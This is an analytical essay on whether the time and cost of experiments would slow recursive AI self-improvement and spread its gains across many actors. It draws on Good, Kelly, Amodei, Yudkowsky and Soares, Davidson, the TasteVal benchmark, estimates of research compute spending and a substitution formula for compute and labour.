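# Whether the need for experiments would make rapid AI self-improvement slower and spread it across many actors

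## What is the claim, and what steps does it rest on?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, which then contribute more. The best-known statement of the idea is by the mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better machines, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The name "recursive self-improvement" came later, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits its spread to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who extended Good's argument in the 2000s.

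Researchers disagree about what counts as an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the word for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The looser definition is more useful because a change of that size would matter to governments and companies even if capabilities never went to infinity. The question is also no longer remote, since AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

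Good treats design as purely intellectual work, which a cleverer designer does better. But engineers also build prototypes to find out whether they work, and an AI researcher with a promising idea usually has to train a model to test it. If these experiments limit the pace of research, a machine far cleverer than any person could still spend most of its time waiting for results.

Forecasters use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They disagree about its speed and its polarity, meaning whether it ends with one dominant actor (unipolar) or several of comparable power (multipolar). Before publishing his famous definition of an ultraintelligent machine, Good (1962) wrote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that it would be desirable eventually to have only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, since several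 might come into conflict. He added that if the machines communicated closely enough, the difference between one and several would become "a matter of definition".

In 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg tied speed and polarity together in a message to the Extropy list, an email discussion group. He had come from a workshop on intelligence explosions, and the confidence of some participants had struck him. Some expected self-improvement to be fast compared with the time society needs to adapt, "creating a winner takes all situation". Others thought it would be "slow enough for multiple superintelligent agents to emerge". Sandberg asked the list what most limits how fast intelligence can amplify itself, and suggested seven candidates:

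- the rate of economic growth
- the availability of investment
- the gathering of empirical information, by experiment or by interacting with an environment
- the complexity of software
- the demand for hardware compared with the supply
- bandwidth
- delays due to the speed of light

Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel quote the message in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore 2011) and reply that none of the seven items on Sandberg's list, including experiments, is likely to prevent an explosion. Both views that Sandberg reported assume that the speed of self-improvement determines whether there is one winner (if fast) or many (if slow). That assumption is at least as doubtful as anything on his list.

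### The argument in five steps

Someone who holds that the need for experiments would both slow self-improvement and spread it across many actors has to defend five steps:

1. Further gains in AI need information that no existing data contain.
2. Thinking, however good, cannot greatly speed up the gathering of that information.
3. So progress is slow.
4. Many actors can run the necessary experiments, or the results leak quickly.
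5. So many actors advance together.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give a current version of the first three steps in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. Their "Embodied Bottleneck" hypothesis is that an AI system may propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but somebody must still check them against physical reality. Chemical reactions take time, heavy things move slowly, and nobody can simulate a novel organism or the weather precisely for long. If AI cannot advance without such new concepts, the growth of intelligence might keep to "the rate of empirical science rather than the rate of computational scaling". Genewein and colleagues present this as a possibility whose weight nobody yet knows. The fourth step needs separate evidence, because the hypothesis concerns only speed and does not imply that the laboratories have many owners or that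 those owners soon learn what the others discover.

### How fast, how many contributors, how many powers

The argument is easier to judge if we separate three questions: how fast AI progresses, how many actors contribute to that progress, and how many hold power at the end.

Slow progress could still be confined to one actor, so speed alone does not determine how many actors take part. Loosemore imagines a first human-level system that runs only on an extremely expensive supercomputer built from unusual hardware, whose owners move slowly. The system might take five years to double its intelligence, and nobody else would have one during that time. In the same essay's fast case, the system doubles its intelligence in two months and runs on open-source software and ordinary hardware, which a great many people could obtain. Loosemore was writing about how suddenly the public would notice and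 made no claim about power, and two invented cases cannot show which combination of speed and concentration is more likely.

Collective progress doesn't have to be multipolar either. Progress is collective when many cooperating contributors produce it, and one company can own all of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. One company would then manage a larger research community than any in history. Genewein and colleagues likewise allow that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances working in parallel.

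*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compared AI agents that trained as a group with a single agent that trained alone under the same caps. The group stayed well ahead on a test that splits the relevant facts among the agents. This is good evidence that many contributors can beat one when each knows something different. It has no bearing on how many owners there would be, since one laboratory can run every agent in the group.

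### Three kinds of experiment

"Experiment" covers activities with very different costs and delays, and the five steps may hold for one and fail for another.

Most experiments in AI research are computational test runs. A researcher changes an algorithm or a training method, trains a model with it (often a small one) and measures what happens. The main input is experimental compute, the computing power used for such tests rather than for final training runs or serving users. With enough chips, many tests can run side by side, but some are still slow. Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more. Small tests can also mislead. In 1962, Good passed on a warning from R. A. Fairthorne that experiments on artificial neural networks may be very misleading if the networks have too few components. Today the worry is that small tests may not reveal what works at the largest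 scale, although researchers already extrapolate some results from very small models.

Physical laboratory work includes growing crystals for chips, synthesising compounds and training robots on real objects. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of self-improving robots, lists sensing, resets, safety, cost and hardware changes among the constraints on training robots this way. A reset means putting everything back before the robot can try again, whereas software can restore its starting state at once. More robots or benches allow more trials in parallel, but they do not make a reaction run faster.

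Trials in society are tests whose results depend on what people do or what happens to them. A clinical trial has to wait for patients to recover or fall ill. Chan and colleagues point out that a vaccine must be manufactured, distributed and given to one person after another. Product use is also a trial in society, but a much quicker one. Genewein and colleagues expect that millions or billions of users regularly interacting with a model could help produce training data just beyond its present abilities. A company with that many users runs a very large experiment every day and can keep the results private.

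Chan and colleagues separate advances in software, which developers can use in further research almost immediately, from advances in hardware, which usually take years of manufacturing and construction. A software intelligence explosion, driven only by better algorithms, data and methods with a fixed stock of chips, would depend mainly on computational test runs. The length of a drug trial is therefore weak evidence about the pace of AI research, but better evidence about the pace of later work in medicine, where an AI system that had improved quickly through software might still wait years to learn whether its drug worked.

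### What would count against each step

**New information.** Some theoretical work supports the claim that no existing data contain what AI needs next. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports a result by Zenil, who argues that language models training on their own output cannot improve without bound unless they keep receiving a signal from outside or build explicit symbolic models. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, makes a similar point informally, comparing a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound becomes noise.

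But a limit on improvement "without bound" does not rule out the explosion Loosemore has in mind, which is a rise to 100 or 1,000 times human intelligence. The word "contain" is also ambiguous. The rules of chess don't list the strong openings, but they determine which ones are strong, and DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play by playing against itself, which took computation but no new facts about the world. The first step therefore has to mean that the missing information does not follow from existing data, however long a machine reasons about them.

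Broad improvement from old data and computation alone, in subjects that lack complete rules, would count against the first step. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models receive, but with only pre-Newtonian science in it. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity. If it did, that would be strong evidence against the first step.

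**Thinking and the speed of discovery.** This step concerns experiment throughput, the amount of useful experimental information obtained per unit of time. Better reasoning can raise throughput without making any single test run faster, if the researcher picks more informative tests and drops hopeless ones early. Genewein and colleagues list this among the forces that could offset research getting harder, since more capable systems may have better hypotheses and need fewer experiments. The step could still hold if better reasoning doubled throughput. It would fail if abler AI researchers needed a tenth or a hundredth of the experiments for the same discovery, because years of work would begin to fit into months.

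In the third step, "slow" has to mean that progress does not speed up to the point where years of progress fit into months. It cannot sensibly mean slower than today, because AI research already depends on experiments and still advances quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for cheaper computation, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms, and round 11.25 down to 10. Researchers found most of those algorithmic gains by trying many small changes.

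AI progress that kept speeding up without growth in human staff, chips or other outside inputs would count against the claim. Cunningham and colleagues estimate what such an acceleration would require. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score, and find that each one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared and is rising. The calculation is rough, but a figure reliably above 15% would be strong evidence that the need for experiments was not holding AI research back.

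A figure below the threshold is harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues note that ideas becoming harder to find could be enough to prevent Good's explosion. Progress could therefore be slow even if experiments did not limit it, so observing slow progress would not by itself confirm the two earlier steps.

**Access and leakage.** The fourth step can hold in either of two ways, so refuting it requires ruling out both. This means showing that only a few actors hold the chips, laboratories or users that the decisive experiments require, and that the diffusion lag, the time between one developer reaching a capability and others matching it, is long.

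This step fits poorly with the ones before it. The most natural evidence that experiments will slow AI down is that they are large and expensive, but few actors can afford such experiments. An experiment can also be slow and cheap, as when a plant takes a season to grow. The claim is strongest if the experiments that limit AI are of that kind, but it is far from obvious that they are.

**Advancing together.** Even if access is wide and results leak quickly, a leader might extend its lead by learning more from each experiment than its rivals do. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in 2008 whether a single project could advance faster than the rest of the world. If the gap kept widening while rivals had comparable equipment and could read the leader's results, that would be evidence against the fifth step.

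A steady gap can be dangerous too, depending on what the lead allows. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, though they add that the diffusion of technology could help to preserve checks on power. Actors six months apart are effectively moving together if that lead gives little advantage, but not if it is enough to disable a rival's defences, even when both have progressed slowly.

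## How far can better reasoning replace experiments?

In a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve scientific problems. *Thinkism* criticized a story then popular among people who expected AI to transform the world almost overnight. In the story, an AI smarter than any human works out within hours how to design artificial proteins and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers the parts of a tiny device that can build more advanced devices.

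Kelly replied that no amount of reading can reveal how cells age, because the data needed do not exist yet. Somebody has to run experiments on living things, and these take days, months or years no matter how clever the designer is. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but researchers have to test the simulation against real cells, which still grow at their normal speed.

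He accepted that such an AI would speed science up, so his argument is much stronger against instant discovery than against fast discovery. The proteins in the story don't fully support either side. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict the shapes of a great many proteins by computation alone, which replaces many experiments. But it could learn to do so only because laboratories had already measured well over 100,000 structures over decades.

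In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. He calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence". An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and a very intelligent system can also run out of other things it needs. Cells and animals develop at a fixed speed, and many experiments must be done in sequence because each builds on the last. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Amodei also lists chaotic systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics as limits. A large project such as a cancer cure may therefore take some minimum amount of time, however intelligent the system working on it is.

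He still expects intelligence to find ways around these limits over time, for instance by developing laboratory cultures to study questions that now require live animals. Biology advances largely through a few new tools, such as gene editing and better microscopes, and he thinks such tools could appear at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers. One of his reasons is that many of these tools could have been invented years earlier. He says scientists had known since the 1980s of CRISPR, which bacteria use as an immune system, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. The history supports his argument less than this suggests, because much of the delay was spent finding out what CRISPR was. Researchers noticed the odd repeated DNA in 1987, but no experiment showed that it protects bacteria against viruses until 2007, and nobody could have worked out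 what it was from the 1987 data.

Amodei addresses self-improvement more directly in a footnote to his essay. He expects AI to help build better AI and to keep getting smarter quickly, and he applies his limits to what the smarter AI can then achieve in the rest of science. On his view, drug trials could stay slow during a fast takeoff, so it gives little support to the claim that experiments will slow self-improvement itself.

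Genewein and colleagues describe an "Embodied Bottleneck", in which new ideas can be tested only as fast as physical processes allow. This would slow AI's general progress only if AI systems also met an "abstraction barrier". According to this hypothesis, systems trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form new ones from raw observation, the way physicists once formed the concept of force. An AI that had to form such concepts would need to check them against the world. If existing concepts are enough to build much better AI, the physical bottleneck would mainly slow the improvement of chips and other hardware. Genewein and colleagues add that purely digital researchers would still have to wait for larger and larger computational experiments, though they expect this to matter less.

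### What waiting costs

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent thinking, programming and writing, and 20 spent waiting for something nobody can speed up. An AI that did the first 80 days' work instantly would finish in 20 days, five times faster. Further gains in intelligence would not shorten the project. In general, if waiting takes up a share *w* of the original time and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the project becomes 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*) times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

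| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Research can become ten times faster only if unavoidable waiting takes up less than a tenth of its current duration. Some fields are far from meeting that condition. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), which examines how AI might help scientists with physical work, describes a doctoral student in neuroscience who spent six months acquiring and training rodents and three months hand-building the devices that record their brain activity. A machine might build the devices faster, but the rodents would still need time to learn. The student was wary of AI advice because one mistake in surgery could waste the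 months of training. In such a laboratory, good judgment saves time mostly by preventing errors.

The formula treats the waiting time as fixed, and the main disagreement is about whether it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept the formula's arithmetic in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster makes the whole trip only two and a half times faster, because the shopper still spends an hour in the shop. But they think a clever enough shopper would also find ways to spend less time there.

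### Can a cleverer researcher wait less?

Loosemore and Goertzel made a similar case in 2011. They granted that some experiments may be impossible to speed up, but thought nobody could say in advance which ones. For example, a cleverer experimenter studying how chips are made might run a set of tiny, quick experiments and get the same information as by waiting for a silicon crystal to grow.

Loosemore and Goertzel also argued that experiments are probably not yet running as fast as physics allows. Research today is limited by a shortage of good scientists, they said, and companies complain about the cost of staff rather than the slowness of nature. They found it implausible that research had reached this limit and the unrelated physical limit at the same time. They expected that if the number of scientists doubled, some of the new ones would invent faster methods.

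This argument is right that laboratories fall short of the physical limit, which hardly anyone disputes. But it leaves open how far short they fall, and a twofold improvement would have very different consequences from a thousandfold one. Scientists and experiments can also be scarce at the same time. A laboratory director who divides a fixed budget well hires people until another salary would add less than the same money spent on equipment, which leaves her short of both. Some researchers do complain about access to the physical world, including designers of fusion fuel capsules in *Beyond the Desk*, who depend on rare and costly time on shared lasers. Loosemore and Goertzel say that an AI with 1,000 times human intelligence might produce a thousand years of science in one year, provided that the speed of physical experiments does not become a significant factor, but that condition assumes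 much of what they set out to show.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more specific about how thought could stand in for tests. A fast and clever reasoner could:

- notice that earlier observations already contain the answer
- find a quicker test that is just as reliable
- run many quick, less reliable tests side by side
- change several things in one test and untangle the results afterwards
- build equipment that performs the experiments faster, such as a bacterium engineered to make every drug on a list
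- design a device that works whichever of the ten best guesses is true, and skip the test

They point to space probes as evidence that people already replace some experiments with careful reasoning. Software engineers test constantly because tests take little time or money, while the builders of a probe think for a long time before launch and equip it with many instruments that they can redirect later.

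Several of these methods save time by using more equipment. Suppose a quick test gives the right yes-or-no answer 70% of the time. A majority vote of 21 such tests, run side by side, is right about 97% of the time. This takes no longer than one test but requires 21 sets of equipment. The calculation assumes that the tests err independently. If a drug works in cultured cells but fails in people, all 21 cell tests will wrongly suggest that it works. The same problem would arise if results from small AI models didn't hold for large ones.

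Einstein's general theory of relativity is Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of getting a great deal from old data. Astronomers first confirmed a new prediction of the theory in 1919, when they photographed stars near the eclipsed sun and found that the sun's gravity bent the starlight by about the amount Einstein had calculated. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers did not need to wait for this result, since the theory already accounted for a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong.

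The history supports this point. The estimate of an eight-year wait for the eclipse test fits a count from 1911, when Einstein published his first figure for the bending of starlight. That figure was half the correct one. He doubled it in 1915 using the full theory, without any eclipse observations.

But Einstein had a lot of data. Astronomers had tracked Mercury for two centuries. Precise experiments had shown that different materials fall at the same rate, and work on electricity and light had already led to the special theory of relativity. In the thought experiment that Genewein and colleagues propose, an AI trained only on pre-Newtonian writing would have almost none of this evidence.

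Mercury also shows how the same reasoning can fail. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by calculating the position of an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's drift, but Vulcan does not exist. Both inferences looked sensible, and it took observation to show which was right. Einstein's success shows that a brilliant theorist can sometimes do without a new test, but we can't tell how often from a list of famous successes.

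The Human Genome Project, their other example, was meant to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and laboratories mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. People removed a bottleneck by inventing methods that let machines take more measurements each day, but nobody deduced the sequence from what biologists already knew. A genome is also unusually easy to divide, because machines can read millions of fragments at the same time. The project is good evidence that intelligence can speed up data collection, but not that it can do without the data.

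### Ten tests or a thousand

Choosing tests well can greatly reduce the number needed. Imagine 1,024 equally likely explanations, exactly one of them true. A researcher who checks them one at a time may need 1,023 tests, and about 512 on average. Another researcher finds yes-or-no tests that each rule out half of the remaining explanations, whatever the result. She needs ten tests, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. If each test takes a week, she finishes in ten weeks, while the first researcher could need almost 20 years.

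No intelligence, however great, can average fewer than ten tests when all 1,024 explanations are equally likely, because a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities. Using fewer requires either earlier evidence that makes some explanations more likely than others or a test with more than two possible results.

Real experiments differ from this puzzle in ways that mostly make them harder:

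- A test that splits the possibilities evenly may not exist. Trying a drug on a cell culture often reveals something about that drug and little about the other thousand.
- Results are noisy. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, even an ideal design needs about 19 tests instead of ten.
- The true explanation may not be on the list. Halving then ends with a single survivor, which is false.

Running many tests at once can also be faster than choosing a few carefully. With 1,023 benches, the one-at-a-time researcher could run every test in the same week and finish nine weeks before her careful colleague. In this simple puzzle, the colleague could finish just as quickly by planning her ten tests in advance and running them together, but in most research the result of one experiment determines which one is worth doing next.

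So the possible gain from better reasoning depends on how many experiments researchers waste now. If they resemble the person testing explanations one by one, a superhuman AI could need only a hundredth as many experiments. If they already run no more than twice as many as the best possible design requires, it could at most halve the number.

### How well do AI systems choose experiments?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this for AI research. Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions. TasteVal tests the last two on eight tasks, such as selecting text for training a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI system being tested describes each experiment in words. A second system, the same in every run, writes and runs the code and reports the results. This separates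 skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming.

Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computing, within a total of 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding system but had no AI help in designing their experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. The main result is a multiplier, which is the expert's computing time divided by the computing time an AI system needs to match the expert's score. If the expert took 40 hours and the AI system needs 20, the multiplier is 2.

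The best of the 20 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed roughly 43% of the expert's experimental computing to get the same score. The 95% interval for that multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn place more trust in the trend. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If the faster trend continued, the best model would need a tenth of the expert's computing about six months after Opus 5.5 and a hundredth after about sixteen. Savings of that size would refute the claim that thinking cannot greatly speed up discovery, at least for computational work of this kind.

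Other results from the same benchmark cast doubt on that extrapolation. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and looked only at the quality of the final result, they found no acceleration, with scores relative to the expert doubling every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can be right, since late in a task a slightly better score may take far more computing. But they show that models are getting much quicker at matching a good human while improving more slowly at going beyond that level.

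Jaffe and Sherburn also tested directly whether more thought can make up for fewer experiments. They made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning while an experiment ran instead of sitting idle, until it had produced 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or the experiment had finished. The model began to write down numerical predictions and set conditions for abandoning a test early. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no gain.

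Models were then asked to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments without running them. A perfect prediction would make the experiment unnecessary. Random variation makes some error unavoidable, and the best models have closed about half the gap between that minimum and the error from simply repeating the last score. At the current rate, models would not close 90% of the gap until October 2030. They are improving much more slowly at predicting results than at choosing which experiments to run.

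The tasks are also easier than real AI research. Each needs only one chip, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also measured experiments run one at a time on a single chip, whereas a large developer runs many at once.

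None of 540 final submissions from the models, and none of about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient runs, contained a component that was not already in the literature. The human submissions contained no new components either, so forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent anything. We therefore cannot learn from TasteVal whether AI systems would find the larger ideas on which a long acceleration might depend.

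There is less evidence on how well models choose problems. *rTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing this by giving agents a published paper and letting them decide what to test next. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models judge which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. The gap suggests that models are better at designing experiments than at recognising questions worth asking, although the experts may themselves be wrong about what would work.

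### Could AI learn to need less data?

Besides experiments that answer questions, AI systems need data to learn skills, and at present they need far more of it than people do. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have needed many orders of magnitude more practice. If every new skill required that much real-world experience, collecting it could take decades.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks this misjudges what AI would do. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), he argues that AI systems could first become superhuman at AI research inside a data centre, then use that ability to find a sample-efficient learning method, one that learns a skill from few examples. Only then would they need data from the rest of the economy. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would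 have about 300 years of experience of every job.

Davidson discusses four ways in which data might get in the way:

- AI might need millions of examples of every job. He answers that this is true of today's learning methods, which AI would have replaced.
- Past progress relied on ever more training data. He answers that software progress means getting the same ability from less data and computing, and that researchers can reuse the same data in each experiment.
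- Companies now raise the quality of data by paying human experts, who cannot demonstrate superhuman work. AI would have to construct better examples itself. He expects this to slow progress but not to stop it, partly because checking an answer is often easier than finding it.
- New techniques would come without the mass of tutorials, discussions and code from which AI learned the current ones. He calls this a "paradigm tax", since AI might understand its own inventions less well than it understands ours.

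Davidson would be surprised if all this made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long, because slowing every improvement by the same proportion does not prevent acceleration. Suppose successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months and still speed up. But the proportional slowdown might grow. If gathering data added 3 months to the first improvement, 6 to the second and 12 to the third, they would take 15, 12 and 15 months and would no longer keep speeding up. Davidson gives reasons to think the proportional slowdown stays about the same from one stage to the next, but no measurements.

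Davidson's case also requires a learning method developed on digital tasks to work in the physical world. He says that trained networks transfer badly between subjects but learning methods transfer well. AlphaZero's method mastered both chess and Go, and the transformer, the design behind most language models, began with text and now handles images, sound and robot control. He adds that human learning evolved for hunting on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory. But the human example shows transfer from the physical world to abstract problems, and Davidson needs the reverse. The transformer is better evidence, but it has usually needed large amounts of new data in each field, and Davidson needs a method that still learns from little data when applied to the physical world.

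Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, objects in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that much of the necessary data does not exist, because AI research depends on practical knowledge that people carry in their heads and on studies nobody has run. He imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. Even then, he suspects that AI developers would need months of recordings to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that such delays would add several years to a takeoff. He also doubts that automated researchers would be good at finding entirely new ways of learning.

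Others in the same article support parts of this. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says that a shortage of human experts limits how fast it can build them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to need vast numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AlphaZero, which took hours to train, with self-driving cars, which have taken decades because safety limits how quickly a car can learn from its mistakes.

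Reed's camera example is a weaker objection to Davidson than it looks, because a software explosion would use existing chips and would not first need to master TSMC's chipmaking. Reed's point about research skill is harder to dismiss, and Davidson partly concedes it. He thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay the full automation of AI research, and he is confident only about what happens afterwards. TasteVal's results partly support both views. Skill at designing experiments has risen fast, perhaps without any developer training for it directly, but the benchmark has found no sign of the inventiveness needed to come up with a new way of learning.

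Even if Davidson is right about skills, he has not shown that AI could do without new facts. Recordings of surgeons can teach a machine to operate because they capture what surgeons already know how to do, but no recording contains the long-term effects of a drug that nobody has taken. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that in automated science, AI should use existing data and simulations to discard weak hypotheses with few resources, but that simulations are often crude and the surviving hypotheses still need physical tests.

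### Mathematics, where nobody has to measure anything

Mathematics can advance without waiting for physical experiments, because a computer can check whether a proof follows from its assumptions. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes it as a field in which the whole cycle of proposing, testing and revising fits inside a computer. By contrast, much of the research at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where DeBardeleben works, needs large machines and rare materials.

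Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow sometimes break down. DeBardeleben lists other OpenAI results, including a disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and ten more results with versions in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs.

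There were other such successes. DeBardeleben reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts from the results. The average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning. He also looked at a public table of the largest known networks in which every point has a limited number of links and lies within a few steps of every other. From the start of 2026 to 7 October, contributors replaced records 192 times, in 80 of the table's 126 categories. He cautions that older reports are incomplete and that the timing does not prove AI was responsible.

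Reasoning was expensive even here. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) put the cost of the fluid-flow proof in the "millions of dollars". Human review has also become a constraint because some of the 722 manuscripts have no computer-checked version and may contain errors.

Success in mathematics cannot show that AI could discover empirical facts by reasoning alone, because mathematical answers already follow from the assumptions. In the fluid-flow case, reasoning can establish that the equations break down under extreme conditions, but only measurements can show how well they describe real water or air in those conditions. Mathematics does show that reasoning at machine speed produces results at roughly machine speed when nothing else delays it. Anyone who expects AI progress to stay slow because thought has low returns has to explain these results,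 but someone who expects experiments to slow it down does not, because the mathematics required no experiments.

AI research lies between mathematics and biology. Its experiments run on computers, so they don't have to wait for cells to divide, but no proof can establish in advance that a training method will work in a large model. According to Chan and colleagues, there is no direct evidence on how far waiting for training runs limits AI research. They suggest ways to shorten the wait, such as improving one model repeatedly instead of starting a new training run each time, and making training more efficient. A developer can also run more tests at once, but only if it has enough chips.

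## Can limited computing power for experiments stop AI research from accelerating?

In an ordinary AI experiment, researchers start with a model they already know how to train and change one thing, such as the mix of training text or the rule that adjusts the model's parameters. They then train small versions of the old and new models with the same amount of computing and compare how well each predicts text it has not seen. If the new version does better, they repeat the comparison at several larger sizes and extrapolate the results to the size of the model they want to build.

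The last step can go wrong if a change's savings grow with the size of the model. Suppose one change saves 10% of the computing needed to reach a given score at every model size. A second change saves nothing in the smallest test, 5% in a test ten times larger and 10% in a test a hundred times larger. A laboratory that ran only the smallest test would reject the second change, but if the trend continued, that change would save 20% in a model 10,000 times larger, twice as much as the first.

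Larger tests reduce this risk but use more computing power. A thousand tests that each use a thousandth of the final training run's computing power use as much in total as one full-scale test. The number of experiments a developer can run therefore depends heavily on how small a test can be and still give a reliable answer.

### How much computing goes to research

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running its models for users. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, basic research, generating artificial training data, and unreleased models. These numbers are rough because they come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in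 September 2024, before the year was over, and Epoch AI had to guess how the company spread its research costs across years.

The pattern also appears at much smaller companies. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put final runs at 9.6% of that spending for OpenAI, 12.3% for the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% for its rival MiniMax. Spending somewhat overstates how much computation goes into experiments, because chips sit idle between tests and after failed ones but stay busy during a final run.

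Two newer sets of figures do not separate experiments from final training runs. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 alone at $8.9 billion. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third, by one estimate, went to serving customers.

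If OpenAI had cancelled every final training run in 2024 and stopped serving customers, it would have had only about 1.5 times as much computing power for everything else. A developer that wants to run ten times as many experiments therefore has to buy chips or get more from each test, for instance by choosing experiments better, which TasteVal measured. Developers are buying chips. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. But a software intelligence explosion would have to happen with the chips a developer already has.

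### Where the ceiling comes from

Economists often describe production from two inputs with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). With ^ for "to the power of", it is:

Y = (aC^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

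Y is the pace of software progress, C is experimental compute, and L is research labour, whether supplied by people or AI systems. All three are measured relative to their current levels, so each equals 1 today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters relative to labour. The parameter ρ (rho) determines how easily one can substitute for the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ).

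At ρ = 1, a fixed amount of labour can always replace a unit of computing. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes C^a × L^(1 − a), and extra labour always speeds up progress, but each addition helps less than the last. When ρ is negative, neither input can fully make up for a shortage of the other, and at the extreme the scarcer one alone determines the pace of research.

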